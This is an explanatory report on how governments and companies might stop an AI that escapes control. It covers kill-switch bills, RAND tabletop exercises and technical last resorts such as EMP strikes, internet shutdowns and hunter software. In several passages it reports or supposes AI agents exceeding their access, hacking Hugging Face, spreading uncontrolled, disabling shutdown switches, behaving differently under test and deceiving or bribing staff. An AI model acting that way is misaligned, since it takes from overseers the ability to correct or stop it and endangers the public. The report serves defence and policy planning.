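On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document of voluntary commitments to four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these commitments into law. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

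Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement gave them the job of coordinating the government so that America "continues to lead the World", and of dealing with companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, but it gave them no power to stop a model.

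The Force has since shown some interest in the question. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force's recommendations on the government's role are due in early February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

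On 3 December officials met the companies again and agreed some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
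- By the same date, each "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

These steps could well help. Better monitoring might have caught OpenAI's agents in June, before any shutdown power would have applied. But none of the published commitments requires a company to keep a working off switch or to use it when officials ask, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no statute.

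### Whether the state should have a shutdown power

Supporters' first concern is whether a company can stop its own system. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes control. Lieu argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. The June order supports his point, because the two sides spent a Friday disputing facts, deadlines and powers that a statute could have settled beforehand. A company less willing to stop than OpenAI was in July might also delay a shutdown.

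The most serious objection is that an administration could abuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The two officials to be consulted under H.R. 9917 would now be Lutnick, who signed the June order, and Clayton. Concealing "a capability, intention, or action" is also a vague ground, and an official with a grudge against a company could probably find an example in its models' transcripts.

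Neither bill offers quick protection against abuse of the shutdown power. The Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the appeals court. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A provisional order can last 45 days, longer than the 18 days Anthropic's models were offline. A hearing before a judge within a few days would protect better against abuse than the reports to Congress that both bills require. Still, the bills should be compared with the present situation, in which officials have already forced a shutdown with no stated criteria and no appeal.

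A shutdown could also disrupt organizations that depend on the models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and a hospital or power company may have no substitute ready. H.R. 9917 requires CISA to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the section on emergency orders requires only that they be proportionate. The fallback to an earlier version would help most, and Congress could make it compulsory instead of leaving it to CISA. Officials will also become more reluctant to order a shutdown as companies hand more work to AI, so a law that looks strong in 2026 could be nearly unusable a few years later.

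Critics also fear that attackers could use the switch. An opinion article in CyberScoop calls it a backdoor and says Washington proposes one whenever a new technology alarms it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that a switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. Under the bill, however, the Secretary orders the company to turn the model off and gets no direct access to its systems. Anthropic carried out such a shutdown in under five hours in June without such a law. The added danger is therefore smaller than the word "backdoor" implies. It is still real if a mandated switch is faster, more standardised and better known than what companies have now, because a foreign attacker who gained control of it could disable services across the country at once. An AI agent with administrator access might also disable the switch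 before anyone could use it, and OpenAI's agents obtained such access to a research cluster in July.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The bill's requirements assume that the company controls the machines its model runs on. If a copy were running on machines the company did not control, the Secretary could fine the company $20 million a day, but the fine would not stop the copy.

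## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which officials face an AI that no one controls

An order to shut down an AI works only if a company can carry it out. No government has yet faced a spreading AI that no company controls, so the most direct evidence of how officials would handle one comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis. RAND ran one called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October. The players first had to decide whom to blame, and much of what they recommended depended on that decision. They also tried to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the United States could do it.

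### Two meetings, one week apart

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different people each time. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the national security adviser who had called the meeting. Each player represented a department's interests but did not have to imitate anyone who had led it. After an expert briefed them on events, the players discussed courses of action from their imaginary staff and recommended a response to the president.

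The scenario took place in late 2025 or early 2026, in a world where politics, technology and computer vulnerabilities had barely changed. At the first meeting, the players learned of a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide, and an intelligence assessment reported similar attacks worldwide. Nobody could say who was responsible. The options included military action against suspected states and switching off digital systems to contain AI agents.

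At the second meeting, set a week later, the players heard that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

The four groups were quite different:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior decision-makers in government | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
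| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of them were in the fourth group, so analysts heavily outnumbered officials in the other three. RAND invited officials from the departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. RAND does not list the Department of Homeland Security, although CISA, part of that department, would have a large role in the recovery.

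### The attribution dilemma

All four groups spent part of the first meeting trying to work out who had attacked. If it was China, players considered it an act of war and wanted a response assertive enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's cooperation quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

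The United States can hardly mobilise against China in the South China Sea while asking it for close cooperation on network security, so misidentifying the attacker could do serious harm. If Washington mobilises and the culprit is an AI, it loses a partner it badly needs while the AI keeps spreading, and it risks a war over an attack that China did not make. If Washington cooperates and the culprit is China, it may reveal details of its defences to the attacker and give China time to prepare its next move.

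Waiting for proof is risky too. Players in every run worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Officials are thus under the most pressure to act forcefully when they know least. This is worrying because Washington can break off talks with Beijing fairly easily, whereas a mobilisation may provoke a Chinese response before anybody notices the mistake.

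The choice may be less stark than the players thought. Washington could ask Beijing what it was seeing on Chinese networks without committing to much. Serious damage inside China would be some evidence that China wasn't responsible, although a state can lose control of its own software. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any crisis, and being able to have a quick exchange like this is probably the best argument for one.

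Players wanted to trace the agents' origin or owner and to learn whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. Knowing who built the agents would not be enough to decide how to respond. If a Chinese laboratory had built them and they had escaped, China would be partly to blame, but its engineers might also be the people best placed to help, much as OpenAI was after its agent entered the Australian Medicare site.

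RAND gave the players the attribution as an established fact, which probably made the second meeting easier than a real one would be. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to identify its attacker, and an ownerless AI has no company to provide such help. A real committee would be more likely to hear that one agency was fairly confident and another disagreed.

Players in other RAND exercises have had the same difficulty. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games about a Chinese campaign to exploit American unrest over AI. Players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack in time to respond. In another exercise, about a Chinese cyber AI, players could not tell whether the attacks came from the Chinese state, an AI outside its operators' control or some third party, according to the newsletter article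 *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*.

### Measures that fit every suspect

Because attribution might take too long, the players in Robot Insurgency looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
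- making plans to neutralise robots, drones and self-driving vehicles that could become dangerous.

"No-regret" means only that a measure does not depend on who the culprit is. Officials are unlikely to regret better defences, but they might well regret isolating a data centre, since hospitals and banks may depend on it and it may turn out not to have been compromised. The players knew that emergency measures could do considerable economic and social harm, and asked for estimates of that harm, which nobody could give them.

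### Doubts about switching things off

Every group tried to shut down machines that might be infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but also questioned whether the United States could do this on a large scale.

Part of the problem was that the players did not know what robots, vehicles and control systems were in use across the country, which were most vulnerable, or what to unplug first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but that list covers whole industries, so an official could not use it to decide which pumping station to disconnect.

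The government would also need help from the companies that make and run these machines, including foreign companies, since many robots are imported. Even with their help, a compromised machine might ignore a command to stop, so some players wanted shutdown switches built into the machines. When players in two runs were asked what the country could have done before the crisis, concerns about security and civil rights came up. These concerns are understandable, because whoever controlled such switches could stop other people's cars.

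The players wanted switches that could turn off the vehicles, drones and pumps that an AI had taken over. The AI Kill Switch Act would not supply these switches, because it deals with turning off models.

By the second meeting, the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. All four groups still wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment over an area.

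The players also planned for the failure of these attacks. Every group wanted backup systems to restart essential services such as finance, food supply and health care. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need another secure way to talk to companies and allies. Yet most of the other plans required officials to reach people outside the room.

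No group planned to abandon AI. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI-based defences against attacks like this one, and wanted a plan to keep developing them during the crisis. The government had a similar dual interest in Mythos in 2026. Players also noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, so officials might need the laboratories' help to analyse a hostile model quickly.

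Two groups discussed what ordinary people should do, and neither reached agreement. Some players favoured a kind of civil defence, in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others answered that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the damage worse. Both groups agreed that the government would need a clear way to explain the danger to the public.

### Wanting to understand the AI

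The agents sent no message, so the players had to guess at their goals. The players said they needed to better understand a rogue AI's motivations and psychology, partly so they could communicate with it. They also suggested rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, since the country had never faced one.

This falls well short of negotiation. Smith and colleagues describe no group offering the agents terms, and players in every run wanted to attack them. Still, just after hearing that an AI had killed 26 Americans, the people playing cabinet members wanted a way to communicate with it, which suggests that they did not see it as just a computer virus.

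Officials would find it hard to determine such an AI's goals. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's investigators could not be certain of the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Officials facing an AI with no owner might have only a captured copy to study, which players in the exercise hoped to obtain. Any understanding they reached with one copy might not bind the others.

### What four runs can and cannot show

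Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of these exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". By that standard, Robot Insurgency did fairly well. The players saw that attribution would be slow and that the government would depend on AI companies for information, and both were true of the Hugging Face break-in a year later. They also identified practical gaps, such as the lack of an inventory of vulnerable machines, that officials could start to fill without knowing whether a rogue AI will ever appear.

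The exercise is much weaker evidence of what a government would do, mainly because the scenario settled so much in advance. A larger sample would not have solved that problem, but the sample was also small, with four runs and 50 people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten runs and 119 participants for an exercise about AI-designed viruses.

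RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control by writing a scenario in which the AI had already killed people, was still spreading and would not talk. Players could not find out that the agents were harmless, or trace them to a company able to recall them. The exercise therefore cannot show whether officials would attack an escaped AI that had done no damage, or refuse an offer from an AI that made one. The players' imaginary staff also gave them courses of action to discuss, so some of their interest in shutdowns may reflect the options they were given. RAND made small changes to the scenario and those options between runs, which makes the runs harder to compare.

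The results are also the notetakers' and analysts' account of what people said. Nobody simulated whether a shutdown would have stopped the agents, or what it would have cost. RAND wanted to know what capabilities and plans the players wished they had, and people answering that question in a fictional emergency, with no budget to keep to, will naturally produce a long list. Their doubts that the country could carry out a shutdown were informed opinions that no one had tested.

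The players may have found the scenario more believable than an average cabinet would, because RAND picked analysts for their familiarity with AI and its dangers and looked for officials who had worked on AI policy or taken an interest in it. RAND's donors for this work include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both prominent funders of research on AI risk, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

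The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, which partly addresses the worry about analysts. Smith and colleagues say that several findings came up in every run, including this group's. These include that participants tried to shut down infected systems, doubted whether this was possible, wanted to attack the agents, and were interested in working with China. It is less clear how far officials shared the views that came up in only one or two runs.

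Officials also bring their own biases to an exercise. DGAP (2021), a German foreign policy institute, described an exercise meant to make European Union diplomats confront a taboo subject, which it turned out they already wanted an excuse to discuss. DGAP warned that as such exercises become routine, policymakers learn to steer them towards their existing aims. An official who wants a larger cyberdefence budget could easily do this in Robot Insurgency, where no opponent was trying to win and nobody had to pay for anything.

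More basically, people may not behave in an exercise as they would in a crisis. RAND researchers studied this problem during the Cold War. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared decisions and the escalation of violence in games with those in real crises. There has been no real rogue-AI crisis to compare with the exercise. The events of July 2026 are the nearest thing, and the White House did far less then than the players did, but those agents had killed nobody and their owner was already shutting them down.

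RAND plans to run the scenario again with some players able to identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the original four would be a fairer test of which preparations matter. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* pools results from 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, but Robot Insurgency is not among the five scenarios.

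### Three exercises with senior European officials

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe exercises with a stronger set of players. RAND Europe ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each brought together 15 to 20 senior officials, who played members of their country's cabinet. (These are separate from the 17 games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*.)

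The European scenario began with criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded the developer that owned the model. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download and run.

| | Robot Insurgency | European exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 50 in four runs, 17 of them current or former officials | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three runs |
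| Their role | The US Principals Committee | A national cabinet |
| The danger | An unexplained attack, then uncontrolled AI agents | Criminals using a state-backed model, then an open-weight rival |
| Whom the state could order to stop | Nobody | FlowGPT's developer at first, but nobody who could recall downloaded copies of the rival |
| What players had to establish early on | Who attacked | Whether this was a national crisis |
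| Foreign cooperation | A back channel to China | Whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries |

While FlowGPT was the only problem, the officials could put pressure on its developer. Doing so meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, and accepting the political and economic damage of turning against a company it regarded as a strategic asset. The officials also had no trustworthy way to judge the risks themselves, so they relied on the developer's assessment. Some proposals would have restricted access to the model, while others aimed to protect infrastructure, for example by simulating attacks on critical systems.

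Governments lost most of this leverage with the open-weight model. A government can tell a company to stop offering a model for download, but the copies people already have will keep working. The second half of the European exercise therefore falls between the American shutdown of Fable 5 and an ownerless AI, because nobody could withdraw the model, but people still used it as a tool and it did not spread by itself.

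The most striking difference between the two sets of exercises was how the crisis began. The Europeans spent time debating what they were facing, because cyberattacks happen constantly and nobody had agreed how many would count as an emergency. They wanted thresholds settled in advance. The American exercises began with 26 deaths and an attack on infrastructure, so participants argued about who was responsible instead. Electromagnetic weapons and the psychology of a rogue AI were also not among the six main issues in Europe, as might be expected when the attackers were criminals.

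The American and European players faced different problems, so their responses don't show that Europeans are more cautious. A German cabinet might also consider force if a cyberattack had just killed 26 people. A real European government would also face a complication that the American committee did not, because the AI Act gives the European Commission, not national cabinets, the power to withdraw a model like FlowGPT.

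The similarities are more informative, since they appeared in different countries and scenarios. Neither set of players had independent experts who could evaluate an AI system quickly, and neither had a clear picture of how exposed its own infrastructure was. Both thought international cooperation would be too slow to arrange once a crisis had begun. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games on quite different problems, also recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate frontier systems without relying on the laboratories' own reports. However, all these exercises used versions of the same RAND method, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

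The European officials suggested that a government that pays for a model or buys access to it could require the developer to disclose information as a condition of payment. This might have helped in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided what the authorities would hear and when. The officials also preferred to give specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk rather than issue broad warnings or say nothing.

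Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are also privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water. One subject is how to educate Congress after a major incident. According to the article, Congress would probably then try to slow or stop AI development, though the planners think it would find this difficult. Joint exercises for company staff and officials would probably be more useful to both, since the officials in RAND's exercises kept asking for information that only a developer would have.

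## Stopping an AI that has spread, from emergency plans to last resorts

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis began, Smith and colleagues report. By December 2026 governments had parts of such a plan for an AI still running on its developer's machines, but had published almost nothing for an AI that has copied itself around the world. The measures people suggest for that case would do enormous damage and might not work.

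### The ordinary emergency plan

Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment. Detection falls mostly to developers, who test a model before release and monitor it afterwards. Outsiders check little of this work, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. If anyone can download and modify the model, there may be nobody monitoring it. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to agree on warning signs, and governments to keep track of large computing resources.

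The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. That would give people time to notice it, but each early sign would probably look minor.

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance whom to alert and practise alerting them. They also recommend protected channels for employees to warn the authorities. Containment then has to be fast. Firewalls and malware detectors may not be enough, and even stronger measures may fail if the AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

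What containment involves depends on how far the AI has got. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the measures into three classes:

- Class 0 is local. Engineers isolate the system, and at most they disrupt one data centre.
- Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, by closing groups of data centres, interrupting networks or disabling robots.
- Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. It could cut billions of people off from medical care, food and water.

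The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt because, as Gruetzemacher points out, an AI that has left one data centre will probably be in many places, not just two or three.

Even after containment, an AI may still exist, perhaps as a dormant copy on somebody's computer, and lifting the restrictions too early would let it start again. Officials would have to find and remove the copies first, and the restrictions would continue to do damage in the meantime.

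### Which parts exist

Developers have done the most visible preparation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks from their models. The summer's incidents showed that a published policy does not guarantee that staff will stop a test after an alert.

California and the European Union require some AI incidents to be reported, but usually too late to help stop an AI from spreading. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a model's weights leaving the company's control counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the controls on it. An AI that had escaped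 and was quietly copying itself might therefore not have to be reported.

Gomez and colleagues prefer the World Health Organization's rule for smallpox, under which a country must report even a single case. They would treat escaped weights and loss of developer control the same way. This seems right, because reporting takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a shutdown.

There is still no threshold for declaring an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage, which matches the top tier of China's natural disaster plan. This definition is clear enough to use, but an official who waited for deaths before acting would respond very late.

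In February, the British minister Dan Jarvis said that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But five months earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In the United States, by contrast, officials have improvised powers over companies but have no published plan for an AI that has left a company's systems.

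### A nuclear explosion high above the ground

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if local containment had failed and an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat had spread or would soon spread worldwide. Vermeer chose three measures that might have global reach and that Washington might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He told Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

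The most drastic of the three uses nuclear weapons to try to disable the computers the AI runs on, or at least cut off their electricity, without targeting people. A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. The fast part of the pulse can damage electronics, and a slower part can damage power grids.

The United States saw some of these effects on 9 July 1962, when it exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, the pulse put out about 300 street lights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link. Radiation from the explosion disabled at least six satellites over the following months.

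Starfish Prime is a poor guide to what a pulse would do today. Modern electronics are more delicate than those of 1962, and far more depends on them, but many devices have some protection against voltage surges. In 1962, most of Hawaii's lights stayed on. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

Even if the pulse works, his estimates of its reach are discouraging. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would be strong over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. At that rate, all of the world's land would take about 1,500, close to the number of warheads the United States keeps deployed.

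The pulse might also fail to disable the AI's most important computers. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Long power lines pick up much more of the energy, so the most likely result is a ruined electricity grid with many of the AI's best computers intact. Those computers would stop when their backup power ran out, but hospitals and water pumps would stop too, and people would need working computers and telephones to fight whatever was left of the AI.

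Other nuclear powers would have minutes to decide what they were seeing. Vermeer warns that without prior communication, the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and even American allies might respond in kind. A president could phone Moscow and Beijing to explain, but this would work only if their leaders believed him while American missiles were in flight. The attack would also break the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in space and the atmosphere.

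Vermeer concludes that using electromagnetic pulses against the AI may not be viable. If officials knew which data centres it was using, they could cut the power to those instead. Otherwise, they would have to pulse huge areas in the hope of hitting it.

### Shutting down the Internet

Cutting connections would leave computers undamaged and might stop the AI from copying itself to more of them. Egypt's government disconnected most of the country during mass protests in 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the main Internet providers withdrew about 3,500 routes, the announcements that networks use to direct traffic to one another. Within minutes, close to 90 percent of Egypt's networks disappeared from the Internet.

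The government restored the connections after five days. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for most of that time, some Egyptians reached the Internet by dialling foreign numbers, and the protests continued. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that the shutdown directly cost at least about $90 million.

Egypt could do this because a few companies, all dependent on government licences, carried nearly all its traffic. Doing it worldwide would require almost every large backbone provider to withdraw its routes at the same time. Vermeer thinks this would make nearly the entire Internet unreachable, at least for people. But most of these providers are outside the United States, and he doubts that the American government could control them all at once. Even if it could, an AI might set up its own routes through smaller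 networks. The American government would have a better chance of cutting the United States off from the rest of the world, which might be worth doing if the AI had not yet spread widely there.

A second method targets the domain name system, which turns website names into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. This makes it politically the easiest way to disrupt the Internet. But many other computers keep copies of the system's records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numbers directly, so the disruption might barely affect the AI even though people would lose the web.

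The third method is physical disconnection. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks, and more than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables could disrupt most of it. Private links and satellites would carry some of the rest, so Vermeer expects this method to slow traffic but not stop it.

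Slowing traffic could still help against a large model. Such a model's files can total hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them over a poor connection would take a long time. Messages between existing copies need far less capacity. A partial shutdown would therefore probably do more to stop a large AI from spreading than to stop its copies from working together.

None of these methods would remove the AI from any machine. Officials would have to find and remove it separately, without the Internet to coordinate their work. Meanwhile, banks, traffic systems, emergency services and the controls of many factories and utilities could fail, and the harm would grow each day the search continued.

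Foreign governments would find the three methods threatening to different degrees. A state that discovered Americans disabling its cables could easily think a war was starting, because armed forces use the same cables. Closing the address book from American soil is less violent, but it would confirm the long-standing complaint, heard especially in Moscow and Beijing, that Washington has too much control over the Internet. Either step would be safer as part of a plan agreed with other governments, which would also solve much of the problem of foreign providers.

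### Sending other software after the AI

Governments already remove malicious software from computers they do not own, with a court's permission. In April 2021 the FBI deleted hackers' access tools from hundreds of American email servers without telling the owners first. In August 2023 the FBI and its foreign partners took over Qakbot, a network of about 700,000 infected computers, and made them download a program that removed the infection. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had removed PlugX, which it attributed to hackers working for China, from 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

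These operations are the most encouraging precedent for fighting an ownerless AI, because they did little damage and a judge could limit what the FBI did. But they depended on the malware accepting remote commands. PlugX contained a command to delete itself, and the French police and a security company had found out how to send it. Qakbot took instructions from central servers that investigators could take over. An AI that made its own decisions might have no such command or server. The PlugX operation also took more than four months, and its warrants covered only American computers.

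Vermeer considers two kinds of tool that would spread by themselves. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would search each machine for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to be good enough at hacking to get into the machines, and the more machines the rogue AI had already secured, the fewer they could reach. Neither tool exists, so nobody can say what percentage of machines they would reach.

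The hunter's one real advantage is computing power. A government could give it entire data centres, while a rogue AI may have to run on whatever machines it can steal. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restraints the hunter's makers would put on it. Without those restraints, the hunter might become a second AI that nobody could stop, but with too many it might lose to an opponent that has none. A kill switch in the vermin has a similar drawback, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

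Even simple software of this kind can go wrong. In 2003 a worm called Welchia deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms exploited. Its traffic disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. Digital vermin would cause this kind of disruption deliberately, slowing hospitals' computers as well as the AI's.

The hunter program would also have to follow the AI abroad. A foreign government would then find an unknown American program breaking into its systems while the AI was already attacking them. Its officials would have as much trouble identifying who was behind the program as the players in RAND's exercises had identifying their attackers. Sharing the program with other governments in advance would help, but it would also give them a powerful hacking tool.

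Vermeer judges these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, though he calls them highly speculative. He suggests using them first and cutting the Internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, prefers to cut the AI off first, because that removes its power and connections faster than software can. Gruetzemacher's order is better for stopping the spread, but the tools need a network too, so after a shutdown technicians might have to carry them from site to site.

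### The timing dilemma

All three measures are for an AI that has already spread, but containing one does far less harm before it spreads. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. The evidence is weakest during that window, because the AI may have done no damage and the alarm may be false. By the time the evidence is strong, the AI may be in so many places that stopping it would do more harm than leaving it alone.

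In a simple calculation, a measure is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the threat is real and the chance that the measure works. The figures below are invented and include only financial harms and costs.

| | Early | Late | Late, with better-protected infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Isolate one data centre | Shut down national networks | Shut down national networks |
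| Cost | $50 million | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Harm prevented if it works | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance that it works | 90 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Lowest probability of a real threat that justifies it | About 0.06 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent |

In the first column, officials should act on very thin evidence. In the second, even certainty only brings them to the break-even point.

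Acting early on every alarm would be too expensive, though. In the summer of 2026, loss-of-control incidents were being reported at a rate of more than 4,000 a year. Isolating a data centre for each one would cost over $200 billion a year at the invented price, twice the harm that officials were trying to prevent. Nearly all of those incidents were presumably minor, but officials need evidence to pick out the serious ones, and they lack it at the start.

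Gruetzemacher's rule for the larger measures is that the harm from the incident should roughly match the harm the measure would cause. This is a sensible test of proportion, but it is dangerous if officials count only the harm that has already happened, because an AI that doubles its reach every few days may have done little harm while they can still stop it. The rule works better if officials count the harm they expect, though their evidence for it may be weak. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence for Class 2 measures, but admits that officials may be unable to get it quickly.

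Making early measures easy to reverse is one way to soften the dilemma. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. American exchanges used theirs four times in March 2020, halting trading for 15 minutes each time. A data centre could similarly disconnect itself when its agents behaved strangely and reconnect after a check, so a false alarm would interrupt its work for only minutes or hours.

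He intends circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow. He wants slower, deliberate escalation against an AI that is resisting, because it could wait for a circuit breaker to reset. But officials may not know at first which they are facing. Automatic disconnection, with a human decision required before reconnecting, would be safer, although false alarms would then do more harm.

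### How better-protected infrastructure would change the balance

Gruetzemacher's main reply to the dilemma is to make a late shutdown much less harmful by preparing hospitals, food suppliers and water companies to keep going for two weeks without the Internet. In the invented example, cutting the cost of a shutdown to $10 billion lowers the probability needed to justify it from 100 to 20 percent, so leaders could act sooner and on weaker evidence. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, though no state has acted on their findings.

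Protection would also limit what an AI could do in the first place. He suggests robots that stop unless human-controlled equipment regularly authorises them to continue, and power stations with a manual shutdown that no software can override. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, defend the general approach, arguing that even a superintelligent AI must obey the limits of physics and computation. A physical switch that the AI cannot reach would work even if the AI were cleverer than the people using it.

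The people near the switch are the weak point. Human programmers wrote the Stuxnet virus, which reached an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were not connected to the Internet, probably on a USB drive that somebody carried in. An AI could try to deceive or bribe an employee. Requiring several people to agree would make that harder, but governments would have to do this at thousands of sites, which would take years, and they may not have that long.

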